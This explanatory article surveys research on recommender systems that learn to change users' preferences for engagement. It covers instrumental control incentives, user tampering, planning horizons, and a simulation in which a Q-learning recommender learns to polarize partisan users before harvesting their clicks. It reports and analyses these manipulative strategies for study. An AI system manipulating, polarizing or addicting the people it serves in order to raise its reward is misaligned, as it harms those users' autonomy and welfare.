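# Recommender systems that shift user preferences, and what they show about rewarding influence over other agents

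## Recommenders, engagement and rewards for influence

A recommender system is software that selects a few items from a large catalogue to show each user. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy et al., 2022) identifies such systems in social media, news aggregators, music and video streaming, online shopping and targeted advertising. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually works without a query. Modern recommenders descend from the "collaborative filtering" of the 1990s, which looks for patterns across users, such as people who liked one item also liking another.

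Many recommenders learn from engagement, which is measured user activity such as clicks, likes or minutes watched. A recommender can raise engagement by finding items that suit a person's tastes. It can also do so by shifting those tastes towards items that are easier to supply, and researchers have worried since at least 2017 that a capable learning system would learn to do this. Researchers who train several AI agents together have also tried rewarding an agent directly for changing what the other agents do. In both cases a learner gains by altering the behaviour of others, so problems found in recommenders may also arise with the newer method.

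### The recommendation loop

A music app's recommender, for example, has a history of the tracks it has offered and what the listener did with each. It offers another track or a list of tracks (called a slate in the literature). The listener plays something or nothing. The recommender adds the response to the history and chooses again.

Engineers write this loop as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a problem in which each decision affects the situation that the next decision has to deal with. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, set one out for YouTube. The state *s* describes the user: fixed features, the time of day and, above all, a summary of past recommendations and responses. The action *A* is a slate of *k* items. Every slate also contains an invisible "null item", so that choosing nothing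 counts as a choice like any other. The reward *R*(*s*, *A*) is the engagement that the slate can be expected to produce. A transition probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *A*) gives the chance that the user will be in state *s*′ afterwards. Finally, a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If a policy π is a rule that assigns a slate to every state, the value of following it from state *s* is

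V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states. In words: the engagement expected now, plus a discounted share of all the engagement expected from wherever the user ends up.

*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) models a music feed with the listener's history as the state and a single track as the action. The reward is 1 for a like plus one tenth of the fraction of the track that the listener heard, so it ranges from 0 to 1.1. The discount factor is 0.9, so a like ten tracks from now is worth about 0.35 of a like now.

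### Prediction, myopia and planning

Not every recommender solves this whole problem. The simplest approach is to train a model on logged data to predict the next item or click. Such a model reproduces patterns in the data and is not, by itself, optimized for any further goal. Matveev and colleagues use a next-item model to estimate how likely the old recommender was to pick each track, not which track the listener would like most.

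Optimization begins when the system chooses items for the reward they will bring. A myopic optimizer counts only the reward of the present step. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, express this as a discount factor of zero, which removes the second half of the equation above. A common form is the contextual bandit, a one-step decision process that treats each arriving user as a new sample, unaffected by the system's earlier actions. Ranking items by predicted clicks is much the same, and Ie and colleagues wrote in 2019 that practical recommenders largely worked this way.

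A recommender trained by reinforcement learning over a long horizon adjusts its policy to raise the discounted total of current and future rewards, so it can give up engagement now for more of it later. The planning horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards count toward that total.

An invented example, on the reward scale of the music feed, shows the difference between a myopic system and one that plans over a ten-track session. If the app opens with a familiar hit, the listener likes it and hears it to the end, for a reward of 1.1, and the next nine tracks bring 0.4 each. If it opens with something strange, the listener only half listens, for a reward of 0.3, but the next nine tracks bring 0.7 each. The myopic system plays the hit. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are about 3.3 for the hit and 4.2 for the strange track, so the system that plans ahead plays the strange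 track. The later tracks may do better because the strange track revealed a taste the listener already had, and Ie and colleagues give probing a user's interests as one of the attractions of planning ahead. But the strange track may instead have created the taste, and the totals would be the same.

The length of the horizon matters as much as the discount. Matveev and colleagues add up rewards over one unbroken run of recommended tracks, so a change in taste that increases engagement only next week adds nothing to their system's reward. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) at Pinterest define an ideal objective that looks further ahead, a discounted count of whether the user comes back within a set time. They do not optimize it directly, because returns are rare, come late and are hard to trace to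 any one recommendation. Reinforcement learning also needs a great deal of interaction data and has to choose among an enormous number of possible actions. They instead give ordinary ranking models extra training signals, including a discounted total of the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation within the session.

The Pinterest case makes it harder to separate predictors from planners. A ranking model trained only to predict will still rank items higher for their good later consequences if later engagement is part of what it predicts. A system's planning horizon therefore depends on what its training target counts, and the name of the algorithm is a poor guide to it. Long horizons have already been tried on real platforms. Ie and colleagues tested their method in live experiments on YouTube and report significant gains in engagement over myopic recommendations, and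 Pinterest uses its signals in its home feed, related pins, search and notifications.

### What "preference" means here

In these models, a preference is whatever in the user determines how they respond to a given item at a given time. It need not be a considered judgement about what the user wants from life, as a preference may be in everyday speech. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents a user's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers *u*ₜ, which can change over time. Each item is a list *x* of the same length, and the value the user gets from engaging with it is the dot product *u*ₜ · *x*. For example, if the two dimensions are politics and sport, a user at (0.2, 0.9) gets 0.2 from a purely political article and 0.9 from a match report. If the same user is at (0.7, 0.9) a month later, their preference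 for politics has grown.

A recommender cannot observe a user's interests directly. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) illustrates this with two students, Alice and Bob, who have just joined a media platform. Each has clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. Their histories are identical, so the recommender treats them as being in the same state, even though Alice is more likely to read an article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a hidden variable for the user's interests to their causal diagram. An arrow runs from this variable to the user's next response, and another runs to it from the previous recommendation, since what people read may change what interests them. They use "preferences", "opinions",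 "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, and much of the literature is similarly loose with these terms.

Recommender systems cannot observe preferences directly, so they have to rely on engagement as an imperfect proxy. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views, especially in large volumes, over-represent fast emotional reactions and under-represent reflective choices. A system could satisfy the preferences inferred from engagement while its users wished they had spent their time differently.

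Engagement can rise because the slate has improved, without any change in users' preferences. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of being recommended a title from users' existing tastes, using a model of two million Netflix users and about 7,000 titles. The model computes each user's current tastes from their viewing history and adds a bonus to any title that Netflix recommends. The paper estimates that recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that they watch it. This effect comes from being shown the title and can occur without any change in tastes. New information can have a similar effect. Someone who discovers a channel may click on its later videos even though they still like the same kinds of things.

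The audience may also have changed. Krueger and colleagues describe an outlet whose inflammatory material attracts people with extreme views and drives moderates away. The average click rate could rise without anyone changing their mind. They contrast this with a change in a user's interests, as when exposure to a false story makes it seem more accurate and, presumably, makes similar stories more appealing. They call both auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in an algorithm's data caused by its own outputs, but only the second is a change in preferences.

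Even a real change in preferences may not be caused by the recommender, since people also change as they grow up, move house or get bored of things. An induced preference shift is the part of the change that the recommender caused, and measuring it requires estimating how the person would have changed otherwise. Carroll and colleagues point out that standard engagement metrics do not detect such shifts. A system that completely overwrote a user's preferences would still score well as long as the user stayed engaged.

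### Russell's statement of the worry

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, brought this possibility to a wide audience in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He wrote that social media algorithms are typically designed to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items presented. Russell argued that the solution is to make users' preferences more predictable rather than simply to show them what they already like, because a predictable user is easier to supply with items that get clicks. He also wrote that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. On his account, the algorithm learns to "modify the state of its environment—in this case, the user's mind".

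*Unknowable Manipulators* (Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter, 2017) had already raised the idea. It treated a social network's feed as a reinforcement learning problem in which the state includes a partial estimate of the user's mental state. In one of its hypothetical cases, an algorithm that sells energy drinks learns that the effective long-run strategy is to disturb its users' sleep. But Russell's version became a standard reference, and Kasirzadeh and Evans start their account of the problem from it.

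His argument applies only to a learner whose training in some way takes future clicks into account, because making someone more predictable now increases clicks later. A system that maximizes only immediate clicks might still change its users, but only as a by-product, because nothing in its objective favours the change. Russell is more exact about this in his later chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where he writes that the algorithms learn to manipulate people "in pursuit of their long-term objective". He also lists, as an unsolved practical problem, how to keep AI systems from having an incentive to make human preferences easier to satisfy.

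Russell described this as already under way, with consequences as large as the resurgence of fascism. That is a much stronger claim than that the incentive exists. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who opened the thread *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but doubted that existing ones did. The poster argued that changing people is hard, and that an algorithm's gain from doing so would probably be negligible compared with the gain from showing people what they already click on. This dispute is about the size of an effect, so the argument from incentives cannot settle it.

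### Paying for influence directly

All the models so far are single-agent models, in which the recommender is the only learner and the user is part of its environment. *Large Language Model driven Policy Exploration for Recommender Systems* (2025) explicitly defines the recommender as the agent and the users as the environment. The user can respond, change and leave, but does so according to fixed probabilities. The user has no reward to pursue and cannot learn to resist.

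In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once in a shared environment, each with its own reward, and getting them to cooperate is difficult. To encourage cooperation, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed adding an influence reward to an agent's task reward when it has a causal effect on what another agent does. They compare the other agent's likely next action, given what the first agent actually did, with its likely next action averaged over the things the first agent might have done instead. The influence reward increases with the difference.

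Suppose two cooks share a kitchen, and the owner pays one a bonus whenever she changes what the other does. She can earn it by warning that the sauce is about to burn or by blocking the fridge. Jaques and colleagues, who rewarded agents for influencing each other, hoped the reward would encourage helpful behaviour, because agents can hardly coordinate without affecting each other. The reward did lead to more cooperation in their test games, but they acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence another in a non-cooperative way.

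Training a recommender on engagement resembles rewarding agents for influencing each other's choices, since in both settings a learner can gain reward by changing how another party behaves, whether or not the change is good for that party. But an engagement reward contains no term for influence. A recommender gains from changing the user only if more clicks follow, whereas the influence reward is given for the effect itself. That effect is a change in what the other agent does at the next step, which need not involve any lasting change in what that agent prefers. The other agent is also learning, unlike the user in a single-agent model.

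## Why a reward for engagement favours changing the user

Russell's worry rests on two causal links: recommendations change the user, and the changed user then engages more. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) analyses a content-selecting algorithm in the same way and concludes that removing either link removes the incentive to change opinions. Later papers work out how far ahead a system must plan to gain from changing its users, and test in simulation whether an ordinary learning algorithm will learn to do so.

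### The path from recommendation to reward

A causal influence diagram is a chart of a decision problem in which the arrows stand for cause and effect. Squares mark decisions, diamonds mark rewards, and circles mark everything else that matters, whether or not the agent can observe it. A solid arrow from one node to another means the second depends on the first. A dashed arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. The diagram doesn't specify numbers or a learning algorithm, so one diagram can describe many systems.

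Kasirzadeh and Evans draw such a diagram for media recommendation, with four nodes for each time step. The state S is the platform's record of recent recommendations and clicks. The action A is the article the recommender picks based on this record. The hidden variable θ represents the user's interests, and R is the reward. The next record depends on the current record, the article and, as with Alice and Bob, the user's interests. The reward is calculated by comparing the two records, which shows whether the user has made a new click. Another arrow runs from the article to the user's interests at the next step.

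An article can therefore produce reward by two routes. In the direct route, Aₜ → Sₜ₊₁ → Rₜ, the user clicks on the article and the click earns a reward, as the designers intended. In the indirect route, Aₜ → θₜ₊₁ → Sₜ₊₂ → Rₜ₊₁, the article changes the user's interests, which affect the response to the next article, and the reward arrives one step later. Because interests can last, the same article may keep producing reward for many steps.

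The indirect route doesn't have to involve politics or anything sinister. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine a singer whose fans like to discuss the music in the comments, so posts about the singer get unusually high engagement. A recommender could learn to show these posts to people with no interest in the singer, because some of them will become fans and engage heavily with later posts.

The indirect route gives rise to what Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, call an instrumental control incentive: the agent can change its expected reward by means of its effect on a particular variable. Their definition relies on a thought experiment. Let U be the agent's total reward and X the variable in question, such as the user's opinion. Let X(d) be the value that X would have taken if the agent had chosen d. Now keep the agent's actual choice in place, but give X the value X(d),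 and write the resulting reward as U[X(d)]. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, given what the agent has observed,

E(U[X(d)]) ≠ E(U)

for every optimal policy, where E stands for the expected value.

Suppose the best choice for a platform is a political post, which leaves the user worked up enough to click with probability 0.6. If the user saw the same post but had the calmer opinions that a cookery post would have produced, the probability would be 0.4. Since the post is the same in both cases, the difference of 0.2 is due entirely to its effect on the user's opinions, and the platform has a control incentive on them.

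Everitt and colleagues prove that the diagram alone shows where such incentives are possible. A diagram with a single decision allows a control incentive on a variable exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through that variable, to a reward. In their diagram of a recommender, such a chain passes through the clicks and through the user's opinions after seeing the posts, but not through the opinions the user arrived with. No arrow leads from the recommendations to those earlier opinions, even though the recommender might get more reward if they had been different.

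If a diagram allows an incentive, at least one set of numbers that fits the diagram will produce it, but others may not. For example, if a user's opinions change but they click on everything at the same rate as before, the recommender gains nothing from the change, even though the diagram has the same arrows. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strengths of different incentives and that it requires the causal structure to be known in advance. It also deals with only one decision at a time, although that decision can be the choice of a whole policy.

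In the diagram by Everitt and colleagues, a post changes the user's opinions and the resulting clicks are counted within a single decision. They suggest that posts which arouse strong emotions might raise the click rate because emotional users are easier to predict. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram, a changed interest affects only the next step's reward, which a myopic learner ignores. Whether myopia removes the incentive to change the user therefore depends partly on how much time the designers count as one step.

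In theory, a designer can stop changed opinions from affecting the reward by basing it on the clicks that a model of the original user predicts, instead of actual clicks. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that engineers usually build such models from past click data, which may already reflect how people react to being influenced. If so, the recommender's behaviour can still adapt to how its users are influenced.

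### When tampering is learnable and when it happens

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the diagram to define user tampering, in which a recommender changes a user's preferences or opinions to get more engagement later. Their definition starts with instrumental goals. An agent has an instrumental goal to influence a variable in a certain way if it has a control incentive on that variable and influencing it that way would increase the agent's expected reward. In their words, the agent has "both the ability and a reason" to do so.

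User tampering is *learnable* for a recommender if it has an instrumental goal to affect the user's interests at some time step. Kasirzadeh and Evans expect an arbitrarily capable learner to learn to act on that goal. A real learner might not, because it may have too little data or settle on a different strategy.

The second definition covers what a trained system does. Let π be the policy that training produced, and let π′ be the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later interests. The recommender *exploits* user tampering if π and π′ choose different recommendations in at least one state.

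Under this definition, a recommender exploits tampering if its behaviour depends on its power to change people, whether or not it harms them. Taken literally, this covers some behaviour that most people would welcome. For example, a recommender might learn to avoid misleading headlines because they put readers off. If misleading headlines had no such effect, the same training might have produced a recommender that used them freely. Because the two policies differ, the recommender that avoids misleading headlines counts as exploiting tampering.

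Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that tampering is almost unavoidably learnable for any commercially viable media recommender built entirely with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is used to take later rewards into account. To do that, the system needs a record of how users responded to earlier recommendations, so the arrow from interests to state has to stay. The arrow from articles to interests also stays, because what people read affects their interests. A designer could base the reward on something other than engagement, such as well-being, but Kasirzadeh and Evans think it implausible that commercial platforms would do so.

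The arrows in the diagram establish only that a control incentive is possible. Changing the user is an instrumental goal only if some change the recommender can cause would also increase engagement. With millions of users and many kinds of content, such a change very probably exists for someone, but that is a claim about people, which the diagram cannot prove.

Although the user's response determines whether the recommender gets any reward, Kasirzadeh and Evans class user tampering as tampering with the transition function, not the reward. The transition function is the rule that determines which state comes next. In their account of reward tampering, the reward function has a parameter whose correct value is independent of the agent's actions. The agent works from an estimate of that value and can raise its reward by corrupting the estimate. A recommender's reward function has no such parameter,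 and a click is worth 1 both before and after the user changes. The user's change alters the probability that a given article leads to a click, and this probability belongs to the transition function.

Under this classification, the remedies for reward tampering that Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss do not apply to recommenders. Those remedies require that the protected variable has no direct effect on the next state. A user's interests cannot meet that requirement, because they affect clicks, and clicks are part of the state.

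### Adding up the judgements of a changing user

The diagrams show how influencing the user can increase a system's reward, but not by how much. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues, 2024) provides a model for adding up the gains and losses, called a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. Like an ordinary Markov decision process, it has states *s*, actions *a* and a rule for moving between states. It also has a set of "cognitive states" θ that the user may be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the user evaluates what the system does, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the user from one to another.

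The same event can now receive different scores depending on which version of the user does the scoring, so a designer has to say whose score counts. One option is to let the user score each step as they are at that step. Carroll and colleagues call the result the real-time reward objective:

U = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ),

where the sum runs over the *H* steps of the planning horizon and θₜ is the user's cognitive state at step *t*. They argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly optimize this objective. A click at noon comes from the user as they are at noon, and the system simply adds up the clicks.

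The mechanism in this model is the same one Kasirzadeh and Evans describe. Treating θ as part of the state turns the real-time objective into an ordinary, fixed reward function, and the system affects the user through state transitions. Keeping θ separate makes it possible to ask how a person in one frame of mind would judge what happens to them in another.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a user named Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can expose him to them or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob values a step with exposure at −100 and a step without it at +10. A single exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values a step with exposure at +100 and a step without it at −100. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his natural state.

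The first exposure is scored by the natural Bob and each later one by the conspiracy theorist, so the real-time totals are as follows.

| Horizon | Influence at every step | Do nothing at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
| 3 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |

With a horizon of one or two steps, the system gets more reward by leaving Bob alone. With three or more, it gets more by converting him, and the advantage grows by 90 with each further step. Similarly, if the process never ends, converting Bob is worth more whenever the discount factor is above 0.55, well below the 0.9 used in the music feed described earlier.

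Neither version of Bob would score the outcome this way on his own. The natural Bob would give three steps of influence −300 and three steps of inaction +30, while the conspiracy theorist would give influence +300 and inaction −300. The real-time total uses the natural Bob's score for one step and the conspiracy theorist's for the other two, and the system determines when the scoring switches from one to the other.

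A critic might say the numbers are wrong because the natural Bob, if horrified at what he would become, should give the first exposure a score low enough to outweigh all the later gains. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two would go on adjusting them without end. They also question whether scores from different versions of a person can meaningfully be added together.

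That last doubt is about whether real-time reward measures what is good for Bob. It does not weaken the prediction about a recommender, because a platform counts every click equally, whatever state the user is in. Bob's scores can also fall far below zero, whereas a click count is never negative. On a real platform, the loss from changing a user would usually be a few recommendations that get no clicks.

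Influence can earn more total reward than inaction even when every version of the user prefers the system to do nothing. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, the user originally gives inaction a score of 5 and influence a score of 0, but once influenced gives them 25 and 20. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, while influencing twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system gains because the influenced user gives higher scores to everything. In engagement terms, this would be a user who has become more inclined to click on whatever appears.

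This arithmetic does not show that the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She values nudges at −100 while tired and at +100 once she is up and energized. Every number in this model matches Bob's, yet many people would think the trainer right to nudge Diana and the recommender wrong to convert Bob. The calculation predicts that a system with a long enough horizon will change the person in both cases.

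Carroll and colleagues measure influence against a baseline, the path the user's cognitive state would have taken if the system had always done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the user's path differ from this baseline. This definition is broader than Everitt and colleagues' instrumental control incentive because it includes side effects. For example, an objective that rewards a system only for behaving randomly does not depend on the user, so it creates no control incentive. But if random recommendations happen to change people, it still counts as creating an incentive for influence. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because side effects can matter in practice. In a simulated recommender described in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), removing the control incentive slowed the drift in users'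 preferences but was not enough to ensure safety.

The baseline is hard to define because a recommender has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the "do nothing" option because a site ranking posts by upvotes would show it by default, though they admit this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### How the planning horizon changes the incentive

Bob's case suggests that, in general, if a changed user yields more reward at every later step, a system that plans far enough ahead will change the user even if doing so reduces reward at first. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for a finite process in which the user has two possible cognitive states, the original θ₀ and a changed θ₁. Every action's outcome is certain, only one action changes the user, and the change is permanent.

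Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step in the very long run, if the system follows policy π from state *s* with the user in cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the starting state and s′ the state just after the user has changed. The theorem says that if some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s′, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε,

where the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never change the user and ε is a positive number, then for a sufficiently long horizon every optimal policy will change the user.

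If the best average reward from a changed user is higher than the best from an unchanged one, the system earns more by influencing the user, given enough time. In the proof, changing the user takes a fixed number of steps and loses a fixed amount of reward. After that, the changed user brings in at least ε more per step on average, so over *h* steps the advantage grows roughly in proportion to ε*h* and eventually exceeds any fixed loss.

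The theorem does not strictly cover Bob, who returns to his natural state when the exposure stops, although the calculation for him is much the same. It also does not specify how long "sufficiently long" is. If the gain per step is tiny and the reward lost while changing someone is large, the horizon needed may be longer than any platform plans for, or longer than most users stay. Whether the theorem's condition holds for the users in question must also be tested empirically.

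Researchers had previously disagreed about how a system's horizon affects its incentives to influence users. Some advised keeping the horizon short to avoid these incentives. Others gave examples of them with a horizon of only one step, and a 2019 talk on YouTube's recommender suggested that a longer horizon could remove some of them. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of the horizon.

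A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes twenty recommendations to draw someone into a new interest, a system trained on episodes of ten can never complete the sequence during training, so it cannot learn that the sequence works.

A longer horizon also gives the system more time to recover the initial loss from influencing a user, which is the effect the theorem is about. The system could convert Bob in a single step, so influence was possible even at the shortest horizon, but the shorter horizons left too few later steps to recover that loss.

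The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon can include costs that a shorter one leaves out. In Carroll and colleagues' example of clickbait, a misleading headline gets more engagement than honest news at first, but the user becomes disillusioned with the recommendations and then engages less.

In a made-up example, a trusting reader clicks on clickbait with probability 0.7 and on news with probability 0.5, while a disillusioned reader clicks on anything with probability 0.2. A myopic system shows clickbait first because 0.7 is higher than 0.5. A system that plans two steps ahead shows news first, because news followed by clickbait yields 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 expected clicks, while starting with clickbait disillusions the reader and yields 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9.

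A short horizon does not prevent harmful changes to users, as the clickbait case shows. The myopic system changes its users for the worse because it ignores what happens to them next. A longer horizon helps here because the damage eventually reduces engagement, and Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But it helps only with harms that reduce engagement within the horizon. In the invented example, the system with the longer horizon still shows clickbait at the last step, when there are no future clicks to lose.

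Lengthening the horizon to remove one kind of influence may reward another. In a hypothetical case from Carroll and colleagues, engineers lengthen a recommender's horizon to reduce clickbait, which lets it learn how to make its users addicted. Shortening the horizon again could bring the clickbait back.

Lengthening the horizon can create an incentive for one kind of influence, and lengthening it further can remove that incentive. In another of their constructed examples, doing nothing earns a reward of 1 per step. Influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step, like a fad that wears off. With a horizon of five steps, influence totals 4 and inaction 5. With six steps, influence totals 10 and inaction 6. Influence stays ahead until the horizon reaches sixteen steps, when the totals are 15 and 16. A designer who tested this system at horizons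 of five and twenty would find no incentive at either, and might wrongly conclude that there was none in between.

Finally, a system that looks myopic may not be, as Pinterest's ranking models illustrated. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that picks each video for the total watch time it predicts for the rest of the session, as they say YouTube's did in 2016. Its predictions depend on what it will recommend later in the session. Suppose engineers repeatedly deploy it, collect data on its behaviour and retrain the predictor on those data. Each round evaluates the current policy and then improves on it, which is a standard reinforcement learning method called policy iteration. If the predictions are accurate enough, the process ends with the same policy that reinforcement learning would have found for the long-term measure.

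Carroll and colleagues add that real systems fall short of this ideal because long-term predictions are hard to get right, users and content keep changing, and platforms filter and reorder recommendations before showing them. They say that nobody has yet studied how much these complications limit a system's influence in practice. Krueger and colleagues had already found that a training set-up with an outer loop that adjusts the learner itself can also defeat myopia.

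### A simulated recommender that learns to polarize

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a standard algorithm would find such a strategy without help. Their simulated recommender shows a user 30 articles in sequence, choosing each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It receives a reward of 1 for each click, with a discount factor of 0.999, so a click at the end counts almost as much as one at the start.

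Each of the five types of user starts with a probability of clicking on an article from each source.

| User | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Seeing articles from the opposing side makes a partisan user more partisan. Each time the recommender shows a right-wing article to a left-wing user, the user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10, or 1.055 on average. The same happens to right-wing users who see left-wing articles. Kasirzadeh and Evans capped every probability at 0.75 so that users would not end up clicking on everything from their own side. The centrist user does not change.

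The recommender observes only six counts, not the user's type or any of these probabilities. The counts are how many articles it has recommended from each source and how many of those the user clicked on. It learns by Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward for each action in each state and updates the estimates as rewards come in. Industrial systems would need a version that uses neural networks, but Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the basic one because it provably converges towards the optimal policy. A neural network might have settled on a safe but inferior policy even if tampering offered a better one.

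Each training episode began with a user picked at random from the five types. After training, Kasirzadeh and Evans ran the recommender for 10,000 episodes with each type and recorded how often it chose each source at each step. With all four partisan types, the recommender followed a three-phase strategy.

With a left-wing user, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the episode showing centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's political leaning. In the second quarter it polarized the user by showing mostly right-wing articles, even though the user seldom clicked on them. In the remaining half it showed mostly left-wing articles, which the user was now more likely to click on. With right-wing users it did the reverse.

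With the centrist user there was no polarizing phase, and the recommender's choices roughly matched the user's original preferences. The same trained policy, with the same reward, polarized users only where polarizing could increase later clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the recommender on four types of user that were not in its training, such as one who leaned right but hardly ever clicked on centrist articles, and the same three phases appeared.

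The simulation's settings explain when the learned policy switches from polarizing to harvesting. When the recommender shows a strong-left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one, it loses 0.3 clicks on average, but the probability of a click on each later left-wing article rises from 0.4 to about 0.42. The recommender needs at least 14 further left-wing recommendations to make up the loss. With 30 steps, polarizing therefore stops being worthwhile around the halfway point, which is when the learned policy switches. A recommender with a horizon of ten steps would not have gained clicks by polarizing this user.

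Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the rewards of the recommender that had learned to polarize with those of two simpler recommenders. One chose sources at random throughout. The other, modelled loosely on a bandit, chose at random for the first third of the episode and then stuck to whichever source had the highest click rate so far. They report that the bandit-like recommender earned "similar cumulative rewards" to the polarizing one.

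A rough calculation for the strong-left user is consistent with this. The three-phase strategy raises the probability of a click on left-wing articles to about 0.6 and yields between 11 and 12 clicks over the episode. The bandit-like recommender happens to show three or four right-wing articles during its random phase, which raises the probability to about 0.48. If it then settles on the correct source, its total falls in the same range, because it polarizes the user much less but starts getting the likely clicks earlier. A recommender given the user's type from the start could gain more from tampering. Showing only left-wing articles would yield an expected 12 clicks, while showing about eleven right-wing articles first would yield more than 14.

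Kasirzadeh and Evans think the similar rewards make the result more worrying, because the algorithm arrived at the polarizing policy each time they retrained it, even though a safer policy would have brought about as much reward. The similar rewards also suggest, more reassuringly, that a platform could give up systematic polarizing and lose very little reward, at least in this environment. The person on the Effective Altruism Forum who doubted that changing people would bring an algorithm much extra engagement could also cite this result.

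Kasirzadeh and Evans built a polarization effect into their simulation to see whether the recommender would exploit it. This invites the objection that the simulation was bound to produce polarization, but they were not trying to simulate the effect accurately, and they acknowledge that it is a significant simplification. They based it on research in which people who saw large amounts of content from the opposing political side often became more polarized.

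The design did not guarantee that outcome. The recommender had no information that users could change and was not rewarded for changing them. It had to infer the user's side from a few clicks, then take several steps with low reward to gain more later. The experiment shows that an ordinary algorithm with an ordinary engagement reward can find such a plan when one exists. It provides no evidence about whether real people respond in this way, or by how much.

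The recommender keeps showing articles with low expected reward before switching sides, and Kasirzadeh and Evans infer exploitation from this. But their own definition requires a comparison with a second recommender, trained in a world where articles do not change anyone. The centrist user provides only part of that comparison, because a centrist also starts with different preferences.

The simulation also makes tampering more rewarding by assuming that users stay for all 30 recommendations, however many unwelcome articles they see. This assumption is separate from how strongly people polarize. A real left-wing reader who was shown seven or eight right-wing articles in a row might close the app. The recommender would then have lost engagement while showing those articles, without getting the higher engagement that polarization would have brought later.

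## How learning algorithms come to exploit the shifts they cause

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained their recommender to plan ahead. In theory, a myopic recommender, which optimizes only for immediate reward, has no incentive to change a user to get more clicks later. Krueger and colleagues tested whether myopic learners ignore future rewards and found that some did not, even though their objective was unchanged.

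### Changes of audience and changes of taste

When a crash-prediction system trained on summer data is used on snowy roads, its data shifts, but this is not an auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) because the system did not cause the change in weather.

Let *x* stand for the user and *y* for what they click on. A change of audience, called covariate shift, is a change in P(*x*), how often each kind of user turns up. A change of taste, called concept shift, is a change in P(*y* | *x*), the chance that a given user clicks on a given thing. Either form of ADS can make a recommender more accurate by leaving it with more predictable users.

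Not all auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) is harmful. A collision warning is meant to make drivers brake and so prevent the crash it predicts.

Researchers in a neighbouring field study "performative prediction", which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes as a shift in the data in response to deploying a predictive model. For example, a route that an app predicts will be fastest may fill with cars. These researchers look for algorithms that predict well on data that the algorithms' own predictions have influenced. Krueger and colleagues ask instead whether a learner will cause a shift *because* the shift improves its score.

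They distinguish three conditions. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

If some users are easier to predict than others, a recommender rewarded for accurate predictions has an incentive to drive the rest away. A myopic algorithm that never detects its effect on the audience may behave as if this incentive didn't exist. Another algorithm might detect the effect but fail to learn which articles put people off, so the incentive is revealed but not pursued.

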